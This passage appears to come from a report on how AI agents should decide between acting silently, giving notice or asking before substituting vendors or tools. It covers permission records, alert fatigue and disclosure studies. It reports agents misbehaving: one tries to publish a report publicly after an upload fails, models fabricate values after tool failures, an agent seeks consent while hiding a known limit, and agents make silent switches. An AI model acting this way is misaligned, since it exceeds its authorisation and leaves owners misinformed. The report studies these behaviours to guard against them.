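The threshold is 50% if unwanted help does as much harm as wanted help does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much harm. The threshold rises when the user is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted calendar is more annoying then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if LookOut does nothing.

Asking is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the action, and slightly worse when the user does. Giving an agent the option to ask therefore creates two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one. Users could set both.

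LookOut's calendar opened on the user's screen, so the user could hardly miss it. But if an agent replaces a failed email service, the owner sees nothing unless the agent reports the switch. "Acting" therefore has to be split into acting silently and acting with a notice, a choice LookOut didn't have.

### What an answer is worth

Asking a question is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the agent does. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the *value of information*, an idea from the 1960s that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied to language models. If $V$ is the expected value of the best available action and $y$ is a possible answer, then

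$$\text{value of a question}=\sum_y P(y)\,V(\text{after hearing }y)-V(\text{now}).$$

An agent should ask the user a question when the answer is likely to improve its decision enough to justify the interruption. For example, if the user would approve a second email service at any price, asking about the price has no benefit because the answer wouldn't change the agent's decision.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on a guessing game in which the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify either an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's disease, worth 10. Every question carried the same penalty. The agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence would have stopped, which is sensible with ten times as many points at stake. Across all the tests, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty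 for asking was very high. At the highest penalty, an agent that never asked scored 0 and the value-of-information agent scored −0.96, so it must have asked questions that weren't worth the penalty.

Users can also correct an agent after it acts. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that accounts for this when deciding whether to ask. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the agent asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall, because acting and being corrected was often just as good as asking. The other methods they tested didn't adapt. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when the researchers let them reason for longer, so agents still need a rule about when to ask, even with more time to reason.

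This is a good argument for acting first when a mistake is easy to fix, but the user has to be able to see the mistake. Users can see a wrong answer in a chat, but they can't see a silent change of email service, so they can correct it only if the agent gives notice.

### Permission as a limit rather than a cost

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that offer help unprompted, extend Horvitz's approach to agents that work over many steps. They score each step as

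$$r_t=B^{\text{task}}_t+\beta B^{\text{long}}_t-\lambda_I C^{\text{int}}_t-\lambda_Q C^{\text{ask}}_t-\lambda_E C^{\text{exec}}_t-\lambda_P C^{\text{priv}}_t .$$

The two $B$ terms are the immediate benefit to the task and any long-term benefit that the user endorses. The four costs are interruption, questions, mistakes that someone has to undo, and loss of privacy. The Greek letters are weights that somebody has to choose. The agent's objective is to find the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total over time,

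$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The total for each kind of cost also has to stay within a budget.

Every action must also meet two hard limits: the user must have authorised it, and the probability that it causes a severe loss (above some amount $H$) must be at most a small number $\epsilon$. Tang and colleagues argue that lack of authorisation can't be treated as just another penalty, because a large enough benefit would outweigh it. If using an unauthorised vendor merely carried a $50 penalty, an agent would do so whenever a batch of invoices was big enough for the benefit to exceed $50.

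They keep permission in a separate record, which lists what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent or withdrawal changes the record. A user who has accepted ten similar suggestions has given the agent good evidence that she would accept an eleventh, but she hasn't authorised it. If the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it can't make the change, but it can ask.

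Choosing how to do work the user has already requested doesn't count as an intervention in this framework. That includes variant A, where the agent uses a different formatting library to lay out the invoices.

Nobody has tested the framework as a whole, and its weights would be hard to set. Its most useful feature for substitutions is that the agent removes the actions it isn't allowed to take before comparing the drawbacks of the rest.

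### A model that decides when to ask

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small language model to classify each action an agent proposes as execute, ask or refuse. Most such guard models label actions only as safe or unsafe, but many actions that are harmless in themselves are appropriate only if the user wants them.

The researchers wrote a list of fourteen patterns to define the right choice. Five of them call for a question: a missing detail that matters for safety, unclear authority, a serious irreversible effect, an ambiguous target, and an assumption that nobody has checked. The model first refuses if "refuse" is its most probable choice. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of the other two,

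$$q_E=\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A},$$

where $p_E$ is the probability of "execute" and $p_A$ the probability of "ask". It executes if $q_E$ reaches a threshold and asks if it doesn't. An operator can raise the threshold to get more questions without retraining the model.

The table gives results on 1,436 test actions. A question is needless if the agent should simply have carried out the action, and missed if the agent carried out the action when it should have asked.

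| Model | Correct choices | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 8.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry, which was trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same scheme as the test. The other models had only a prompt, and their makers have since released stronger ones. On an email service that Chen and colleagues had kept out of the training data, Safety Sentry's lead over Opus 4.7 narrowed, with scores of 85.4% and 80.8%, and it asked needlessly about 16.5% of the actions it should have carried out.

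Safety Sentry's use of the user's preferences is more impressive. The test had pairs of cases in which a note about the user changed the right choice, for example because a cautious user wanted to confirm a routine edit. Adding the note cut Opus 4.7's accuracy from 72.5% to 56.5%, but Safety Sentry's only fell from 88.4% to 87.0%. Contradictory or outdated notes caused more trouble, so an owner's standing permissions need to stay current.

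Safety Sentry has two weaknesses as a guide to substitutions. It has no category for notices, so it treats a switch the owner should hear about the same as one nobody cares about. Its "balanced" threshold also minimises the sum of the two error rates, which gives needless and missed questions equal weight. In variant C, where the agent uploads the customer list to a new vendor, a missed question is far worse than a needless one.

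### A worked comparison

A simple sum can include notices and treat the two errors differently. It needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the user would object to the change.
- *L* is the loss to a user who objects, if the change stands unnoticed.
- *r* is the share of that loss that a prompt notice lets the user avoid.
- *n* is the cost of a notice, mostly the time it takes to read.
- *q* is the cost of a question, including the delay.

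A silent switch costs the user *L* with probability *p*. A notice costs *n* whatever happens, and an objecting user still suffers the part of the loss that it came too late to prevent. A question costs *q* and, if the user answers it correctly, prevents the whole loss. The expected costs are therefore

$$\text{silence}=pL,\qquad \text{notice}=n+p(1-r)L,\qquad \text{question}=q.$$

The figures below are an illustration, not measurements. They assume that a notice costs $0.50, a question costs $6 and the owner has a 10% chance of objecting. (Real costs of interruption vary with the person and the task.)

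| | A: different formatting library | B: second service, existing account | C: new vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if unnoticed (*L*) | $2 | $200 | $200 |
| Share a notice saves (*r*) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Silence | **$0.20** | $20 | $20 |
| Notice | $0.54 | **$4.50** | $18.50 |
| Question | $6 | $6 | **$6** |

Silence works best for variant A, a notice for variant B and a question for variant C. Variants B and C have the same chance of an objection and the same possible loss, but a notice can prevent more of the loss in B. If the owner hears promptly about the second email service in B, they can stop the batch or warn customers about the unfamiliar address. After a notice about the new vendor in C, the owner can close the account but can't get the customer list back.

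Calculating the value of information gives the same result. If the agent doesn't ask, its best option costs $4.50 in variant B and $18.50 in variant C, so an answer could be worth at most those amounts. Only in variant C is the amount more than $6.

Which option has the smallest expected loss depends heavily on *p*, the chance that the user objects. In variant B, a notice is better than silence once *p* passes about 0.3%, and a question is better than a notice above about 14%. In variant C, a question is the best option above about 3%. In variant A, a notice makes sense only above 31%, and a question never does, because asking it would lose more than it could save.

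If the owner reads the notice only after all 400 invoices have gone out, it might prevent half of the loss instead of 80%. Variant B would then cost $10.50 with a notice, so a question would be better. To keep most of the loss avoidable, an agent could send five invoices, give notice and pause before sending the rest.

### Where the sum goes wrong

The biggest practical problem is that the AI agent usually has to estimate *p* itself. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether coding agents built on the same model would succeed at 100 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's agents succeeded 22% of the time, but after reviewing the finished work, the model estimated their chance of success at 77% on average. The other two models also greatly overestimated their agents' success.

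The same kind of error would do the most damage in variant C, although these models are no longer new and predicting whether code works is different from predicting whether an owner will object. If the true chance of an objection is 10% and the agent estimates 2%, it calculates an expected cost of $4 for silence, $4.10 for a notice and $6 for a question. The agent would then upload the list silently, at a true expected cost of $20.

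An agent can be almost certain that the second email service will deliver the invoices and have no idea whether the owner minds the change, so it helps to estimate the two separately. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models report each kind of doubt and ask for clarification when doubt about the request was high. On a set of household tasks, half of them missing important details, this improved a combined score for asking at the right times by 36% over the better of two methods that used a single confidence figure.

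It may also help to make the estimate before the agent has found a replacement. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' cases, a model gave a task a 45% chance of success before anyone had started it, then raised this to 82% after seeing a plausible but faulty solution.

A user's past decisions help an agent predict what they would allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a system that predicted whether people would let an agent share particular data. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, but only 66.9% of the time when it had no record of the person's earlier choices. A history of one to four requests improved this by 10.8%. Prediction is hardest when a new owner faces a new kind of substitution, and asking then gives the agent a record to use in later decisions.

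However, an agent can't learn from silent switches whether owners mind, because owners can't object to a switch they never hear about. An agent that estimated *p* by counting objections would find none after its silent switches, conclude that nobody minds and make more of them.

Rare, large losses cause a different problem because the result of the calculation depends almost entirely on a probability that neither the agent nor the owner is likely to know. Suppose the new vendor in variant C has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the customer list, and a leak would cost the firm $100,000. That adds $100 to the expected cost of the upload, five times the original $20. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it adds $10. The limit on severe losses in Tang and colleagues' framework stops a large benefit from outweighing a catastrophe, but the agent still has to estimate the catastrophe's probability.

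Finally, the calculation treats an objection only as a loss to minimise. If the chance that the owner objects to the new vendor falls to 1%, silence costs $2 and a question still costs $6, but most owners would expect to decide who receives their customer list. Legally, too, an agent's confidence that a principal would approve a conflict of interest often doesn't replace the principal's consent.

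### Should fixed rules override the sum?

Three rules would cover most of these failures. The agent would have to ask the user before replacing a vendor the user named, before sending personal or confidential data to a new recipient, and before making a switch that benefits its maker or deployer. Explicit standing permission could satisfy any of these rules.

The main argument for such rules is that they depend on facts rather than on the agent's opinion of what the owner would think. A harness can check whether the vendor's name matches the one in the instruction and whether the firm has sent data to that vendor before. For the third rule, it would need a list of the companies that own or pay the agent's maker and deployer. An overconfident model can't override a check that runs outside it. An owner can also understand a rule like "never send my customer list anywhere new without asking"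 much more easily than a threshold of 3%.

Fixed rules also still apply when an agent changes its plan, which is when substitutions happen. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it and trace it afterwards. It recommends that permission systems keep their limits in place when the agent changes its plan, and separate what the agent may do from what the user asked for.

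Chen and colleagues object that rules about whole categories produce too many questions, and they worry that routine interruptions train people to approve important alerts without scrutiny. Asking about every tool the owner named would include an email service they may have named out of habit, and a rule for tools that receive data would apply to almost everything online.

There is also evidence that asking people protects them less than it should. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group had to approve each action individually, a second relied on automated review, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading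 private data.

The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group with individual approval, and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and mostly said yes when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

This is a serious objection to relying on questions, but a weaker one to the three rules. The study's categories were broad, and the rules reduced prompts only from 18 to about 11. The groups also differed in several ways, so the rules may not have caused the difference. Still, the results suggest that "never" is the safer setting for anything an owner is sure about, because an "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a busier moment.

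The information included in the question also matters. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a shop's agent that noted privately that it could cancel only a whole order, not a single item. It then asked the customer to confirm a cancellation without mentioning this limit, and the customer did. When another version of the agent disclosed the limit, the customer decided not to cancel. Requiring an agent to ask about variant C achieves little if the question doesn't mention the upload.

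An honest notice can't always replace a question. In one case in *AgentAbstain*, a model found that a tool was missing, told the user, and carried on with the later steps. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the user had required the tool.

On balance the three rules are worth having, and they cost less than they seem to. In variant B, the rule about named vendors makes the agent ask, at a cost of $6, when a notice would cost $4.50. But if the owner answers "yes, and do the same next time", the agent can record a standing permission. At the next outage there is almost no chance of an objection, so the switch costs only the $0.50 for a notice, which saves more than the extra $1.50 spent on asking.

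The rule about data needs the most careful drafting. It should cover customer lists, passwords and contracts, but not the name of a city sent to a weather service.

### A decision procedure

An AI agent that is considering a substitution could go through these steps in order:

1. Check whether the job needs a substitute at all. If the email service is likely to be back in ten minutes and the invoices aren't urgent, wait and try again.
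2. Check for a prohibition. If the owner, the deployer or the harness has ruled out the change, don't make it, and report which step failed.
3. Look for a standing permission that covers this service, for this job, at this price and with this data. If there is one, make the switch and give any notice the permission requires. If it doesn't mention notices, compare the costs of silence and a notice.
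4. Without a standing permission, ask if the switch replaces a vendor the user named, sends personal or confidential data to a new recipient, or benefits the agent's maker or deployer.
5. Ask if the switch could cause a loss that the owner couldn't absorb or reverse, even if that seems unlikely.
6. In all other cases, compare the expected costs of silence, a notice and a question. Base the chance of an objection on the owner's past answers, or on a cautious default that the developer sets. If two options cost about the same, choose the one that tells the owner more.

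The order matters because each step can make the later ones unnecessary. The agent compares downsides last, so a low estimate of *p* can't override a prohibition or excuse the agent from asking about a new data recipient. If the facts change, for example because the second email service fails too, the agent should start again from the first step.

A question can follow the package travel model by giving the user a time limit and stating what the agent will do if the user doesn't reply. It should also disclose any interest the agent's maker has in the choice.

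If no answer comes within the time limit, the agent should choose the option that commits the owner to the least. LookOut did something similar. It based its waiting time on how likely the user was to want help, then apologised and disappeared. Tang and colleagues suggest that when risk is high, an agent should assist or ask instead of acting. With the invoices, the agent should save them as drafts, try the original service again and leave a message listing those still unsent.

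The agent should not upload the customer list before the owner answers, even when the cost comparison favors doing so. Suppose a deadline is approaching and missing it would cost $50. Waiting for an answer would then cost at least $50, compared with $18.50 for uploading the list and sending a notice. But the owner's absence doesn't make the upload any easier to reverse.

An owner who doesn't want to risk that loss can write an emergency exception into the scope, or name a colleague the agent can ask.

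If the owner doesn't reply "yes" until the next morning, the agent should check that the facts in its question still hold before it acts. The original service may be working again, in which case the firm no longer needs the new vendor.

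## Keeping notices and questions worth reading

A cost comparison that prices a notice at $0.50 and a question at $6 leaves out how each message affects the others. An owner who gets thirty messages a day from an AI agent will probably skim the thirtieth or not open it. Needless messages therefore reduce the value of useful ones, because a notice prevents no loss if nobody reads it.

### What an interruption costs

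In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German students, to play a human-resources manager answering a backlog of email. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question they had to answer at once. Not counting the time spent on those questions, people finished the emails in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when left alone. When interrupted, they made no more mistakes and were just as polite, though they wrote a little less. But their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues think people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose.

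In *Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Completion Time*, Conard and Marsh (2010) found almost the opposite when 110 students worked on a 100-piece jigsaw. Students left alone finished 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted four times, and hardly anyone felt stressed. The tasks may explain the difference, since a hurried person can write a shorter email but can't leave pieces out of a jigsaw.

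In both experiments, interruptions had drawbacks beyond the time it took to answer them. In the email experiment, on-topic questions about human resources were no less disruptive than questions about hot dogs for the company party.

Both experiments forced people to respond immediately, but an AI agent rarely needs an immediate response. A notice can wait in the owner's inbox, and a question with a 4 p.m. deadline can wait until the owner finishes a phone call. The agent should save phone alerts for messages that lose their value within minutes.

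### When people stop reading

Hospitals have long had alarms that staff learn to ignore. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% of alarms need no action. Nurses become desensitised and respond late or not at all, which is called *alarm fatigue*. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 articles. In one of them, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse quoted in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm.

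Written on-screen alerts are closer to what an AI agent sends. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York whose software showed reminders about care such as vaccines and tests. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given one. If that effect compounds, two extra reminders would roughly halve acceptance. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

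Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians didn't tire of a new reminder simply because it had been around for months, though the study tracked only six new reminders. The study was observational, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the pattern. Still, repeated notices seem like the first thing to cut. An agent that switches email services during an outage should report the outage once rather than with every invoice it sends.

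The figures for coding agents' questions are similar. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands.

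Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like habit, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to click. All the testers were working in a test environment and had less to lose than someone running a business. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most of the prompts with an automated check.

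Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic explains that they stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. They can't watch for a tool or vendor change that the agent doesn't report, so the less users approve in advance, the more they depend on notices.

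### What a habitual yes is worth

Suppose one prompt in a hundred asks for something the owner would refuse after reading it properly. If owners approve 86.4% of those prompts, as the testers did, and 97% of the harmless ones, then the chance that an approved action is unwanted is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.864}{0.01\times0.864+0.99\times0.97}\approx0.9\%.$$

The chance was 1% before anyone asked, so the approval adds almost no information. The log will still show a "yes" next to the new vendor's name, but the owner clicked it out of habit, so the company can't rely on it as informed consent in any useful sense.

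Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans may contain more to disagree with. They are also rarer, and users see them while still thinking about what the job is for.

### Asking less and asking better

One remedy is to limit how many questions the agent can ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models, from Llama 3.3 to GPT-6 Astra, in four customer-service domains: retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the customer and gave details only when asked. An *interruption budget* of $N$ let the agent send at most $N$ messages asking for optional input. Identity checks and confirmations required by company policy didn't count.

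A plain count treats a good question and a pointless one alike, so Zhang and colleagues also defined a *user-attention cost*. With the weights they chose, it is

$$A=\sum_{q}\left[1+\left(1-\frac{r(q)}{20}\right)+\left(1-\frac{v(q)}{10}\right)\right].$$

Each question adds one unit to the agent's penalty, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if it isn't worth asking. A language model scores readability out of 20 and value out of 10 without seeing the reply. It gives a high value score only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, the conversation doesn't already contain it, and the agent can't look it up.

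For example, an agent might ask "Which email service do you use?" when the owner's instruction already names one. That question might score 19 for readability but only 1 for value, for a penalty of 1.95 units. A longer question about uploading the customer list might score 16 for readability and 9 for value, for a penalty of 1.3 units.

Human judgments support this emphasis on value and suggest that pointless questions tire people more than long ones. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations in which the agents had asked equally often. When they picked one as more tiring, it was the one with the higher attention cost 75% of the time. The value score alone matched their choices 73.6% of the time, while question length did little better than chance.

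With no limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session on average and earned 49.4 out of 100 for the tasks. Budgets had these effects:

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Points of reward lost | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last column better measures what a budget loses. Agents that asked nothing still earned much of the reward, so an agent can keep 86% of the total and still lose half of what asking questions added. A budget of three looks like a reasonable tradeoff, because the questions beyond it added about half as much reward per unit of attention as the average question.

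The limit on questions has to be enforced, because telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the cost by only 16%. The right number of questions also depends on the model. In the telecoms tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over asking none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

A budget doesn't determine which questions the agent asks, so Zhang and colleagues added *memory-guided review*. Before a question goes out, a second call to the same model checks it against a memory containing the user's replies word for word, a summary of the task and links to the evidence. The reviewer approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it. The review cut attention cost by another 12.7%, while average reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9. It removed 20% of the questions with value scores of 4 or below, but only 5% of those with scores of 8 or above.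 Without the memory, review slightly lowered both reward and the value of the agents' questions at equal attention cost.

In the shopping tasks, the reviewer sometimes treated options listed on a product page as preferences the customer had expressed, and blocked questions it should have let through. Requiring it to give a grounded reason for each block reduced this mistake and raised reward by 5.2 points on the three models tested. An agent choosing a substitute could make a similar mistake if it found a second email service among the firm's accounts and concluded that the owner had approved it.

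An AI agent that handles vendors would need one change to this design. When the agents in the study used up their question budget, they received a message to continue with reasonable defaults and their best judgment. That is fine for choosing a shirt, but when an email service fails, it could lead the agent to upload the customer list to a new vendor. Questions that the three fixed rules require, on named vendors, personal data and conflicts of interest, should therefore not count against the budget, just as required confirmations did not in the study. For everything else, an agent with no questions left should choose the option that commits the owner to the least.

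These experiments used simulated customers, and the results depended on how much information the customers volunteered. In a separate set of research tasks, budgets reduced demands on users' attention by 15.6%, much less than in the customer experiments, and lowered reward by 3.1 points. Designers can use these numbers as a starting point for their own tests.

### When to stop for a check

On a long job, the agent also has to decide how much to do before someone checks its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise AI agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to do all this at the end.

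Zhou and colleagues turned the pattern into a model of expected time. If the user has checked everything up to step $i$ and will next check at step $j$, the expected time is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$T[i,j]=t_{\text{confirm}}+P_{\text{ok}}\,T^*[j]+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}P_m\left(t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{correct}}+t_{\text{redo}}+T^*[m-1]\right).$$

Here $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the chance that every step since the last check is right, $P_m$ is the chance that the first mistake is at step $m$, and $T^*$ is the expected time from that point on if the later checks come at the best places. Software works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected time, balancing the time wasted on confirmations when checks are frequent against the time wasted on repairs when they are rare. In the shopping task, each of eight steps had an 87.5% chance of success, so the whole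 run had only a $0.875^8\approx34\%$ chance of being right.

The researchers then gave 48 people simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. People finished in 229 seconds on average when they checked along the way, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of them (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks where the agent made an early mistake, which the checks shortened by about 29%. The checks made little difference when the mistake came in the middle and added 4.5% to the time when it came late.

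Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so the savings would be smaller with an agent that usually gets things right. The model counts only time, so it gives no reason to check before uploading a customer list if the upload is quick and likely to work. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks on high-stakes actions to future work. The schedule can follow the model for ordinary steps, but a step the owner can't reverse needs its own check beforehand.

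### Standing permissions with limits

A standing permission saves more attention than better wording does, because it removes the question. But people who are tired of prompts tend to write permissions that are far too broad. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that always allows certain commands. According to Anthropic, 43% had rules for general-purpose programs such as Python, which in practice allow almost anything.

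A permission also covers only what the user had in mind when giving it. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, where nobody had wanted it. An automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

For the invoices, a useful permission might look like this, with Alder as the firm's usual email service and Birch as the second one (both names are invented):

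> If Alder has been down for an hour, send invoices through Birch. You can spend up to $20 extra per batch and $60 extra per month. Don't use Birch for anything except invoices, and don't send customer data to any other company. Tell me once per outage, before most of the batch goes out. This permission ends on 31 December.

The monthly limit stops small charges from adding up, and the end date makes the owner reconsider after Birch has had time to change its prices or terms. The agent should store the owner's exact words, because a summary such as "owner is fine with Birch" would leave out every limit.

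The agent can suggest a permission like this just after the owner answers a question about the same thing, but it shouldn't infer one from the answer. Anthropic describes this kind of mistake in its account of building auto mode, where an automated reviewer found something that resembled approval and didn't check whether it covered the action.

### Asking at the start, and asking together

Early mistakes cost the most to repair, and people seem to examine plans more carefully than individual prompts. Both are reasons to ask about likely substitutions before the job begins:

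> I'm about to send 400 invoices through Alder. If it's down for more than an hour, may I use Birch? That would cost about $12 more, and customers would see a different sender address. Otherwise I'll save the invoices as drafts and tell you.

This is also the right question for variant B, the switch to the firm's second service, when the owner hasn't already given permission. The owner can answer it while still at the desk. But an agent can't foresee every failure, and a list of twelve hypothetical problems would be as tiring as twelve prompts. The agent should ask only when a failure is reasonably likely and the obvious replacement would be consequential.

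When several questions come up together, it makes sense to send them in one message, but a budget that counts messages encourages agents to pack too much into each one. Messages in Zhang and colleagues' study already contained about two questions on average, and their readability score penalises bundling. The bigger risk is that a single "yes" will cover two different decisions. For example, "May I use Birch, or open an account elsewhere if Birch fails too?" combines a $12 charge with a new contract and an upload of customer data. The agent should number the decisions and let the owner answer each separately.

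Notices are easier to combine than questions because they don't need answers. The agent can save small changes for a daily summary, but it can't delay a notice that gives the owner a chance to stop something.

### What to write

A good notice or question states what the owner asked for, what the agent used or wants to use, why, what will be different and how to undo it. For variant B under the standing permission above, the notice could be:

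> I've sent the first 5 of your 400 invoices through Birch instead of Alder. Alder has been down since 9:00, and your rule allows the switch after an hour. The batch will cost about $12 more, and customers will see a different sender address. I'll send the other 395 at 10:45. I'll hold them if you reply "stop" before then, but I can't unsend the first 5.

Here is a bad notice about the same switch:

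> I hit a small problem with the email provider but found a workaround. Your invoices are on their way!

The message is true, but the owner doesn't learn from it which company sent the invoices, what it cost or why a customer might ring to ask whether the bill is genuine. "Small problem" also suggests that the message isn't worth reading. Pasting in the whole log would be the opposite mistake, because the change would be hard to find. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study found long lists of steps hard to search.

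In variant C, the agent needs an answer before it acts. Suppose Birch is down as well, and the agent has found a new vendor called Cedar:

> May I open an account with Cedar, a company you haven't used before, and give it the names, email addresses and invoices of 400 customers? You asked me to use Alder, but Alder and Birch are both down. Cedar costs $20 a month, and you would be accepting its terms on personal data. You can cancel at any time, but Cedar may keep a copy of the data for 90 days afterwards. The company that runs me would earn $100 from the sign-up. If you say no, or I don't hear from you by 4 p.m., I'll save the invoices as drafts and keep trying Alder.

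The decision comes first, so an owner who reads only one sentence still learns about the new company and the data. The message is long for a question, but an owner should rarely receive one like it. A bad version is much quicker to read:

> Alder is having trouble, so I've found a great alternative called Cedar. OK to continue?

This request names the vendor, but the owner would have to guess that "continue" means signing a contract and uploading customer data. It also offers no alternative, though waiting may do no harm. If it looks like the last thirty requests to run a harmless command, many owners will approve it out of habit. A request for an irreversible step should look different, and the button should describe the action, for example "Open account and send customer data".

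The final report needs the same care, because it may be the only message the owner reads. It should put consequential substitutions first, even if the agent has already sent a notice or obtained approval. If the owner said yes to Cedar, the report might begin:

> I sent all 400 of your invoices through Cedar, not Alder, as you approved at 2:10 p.m. The new account costs $20 a month and renews on the 5th. Cedar now holds details of 400 customers. You can undo this by canceling under "Billing" and sending the deletion request I've drafted.

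If an agent opens a notice with "All 400 invoices went out," a busy owner may stop reading before reaching the monthly charge. Changes like the formatting library in variant A can go at the bottom or stay in the log, where they won't distract from the charge.

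## How often AI agents report failures and workarounds today

If invoices go out through a different email service and the agent reports only "400 invoices sent", it may not know about the change, perhaps because the harness rerouted the messages and returned an ordinary confirmation. Leaving out the change is *ignorance* if the agent didn't know about it and *non-disclosure* if it did. "Know" here means that the information was in the text the model had received, which anyone with the log can check.

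The best recent measurements look at whether agents admit that a tool has failed. They don't give a disclosure rate for changes of vendor, but they are still useful because a failed tool is a common reason for switching, and an agent that hides the failure can hardly explain the switch.

### Failures that nothing announces

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does when its only tool fails. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a flight's status. The model had to call the tool, which returned nothing usable however often the model retried, so the right answer was always that the lookup had failed.

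The researchers counted two kinds of answer as dishonest. In a *fabrication*, the model gives a value anyway, either by inventing one or by passing on garbled text as if it were the answer. In an *unfaithful refusal*, it gives no value but makes up a reason, such as a policy against sharing account balances. If $N_F$ and $N_U$ are the numbers of each in $N$ trials, the dishonest rate is

$$\text{DR}=\frac{N_F+N_U}{N}.$$

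The main results cover the 688 requests that the tool should have been able to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, answered 10.2% of them dishonestly with a neutral prompt and 14.1% with a business-style prompt that told it to base its answer on the tool's output. With the prompt that comes with CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the rate was 24.7%. Nearly all of the dishonest answers were fabrications, and made-up excuses were rare.

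The type of failure mattered far more than the prompt. These are the rates with the business-style prompt:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error status, after a server fault or a timeout | 0% |
| A success status, with the text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A success status and no data | 8.1% |
| A success status, with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
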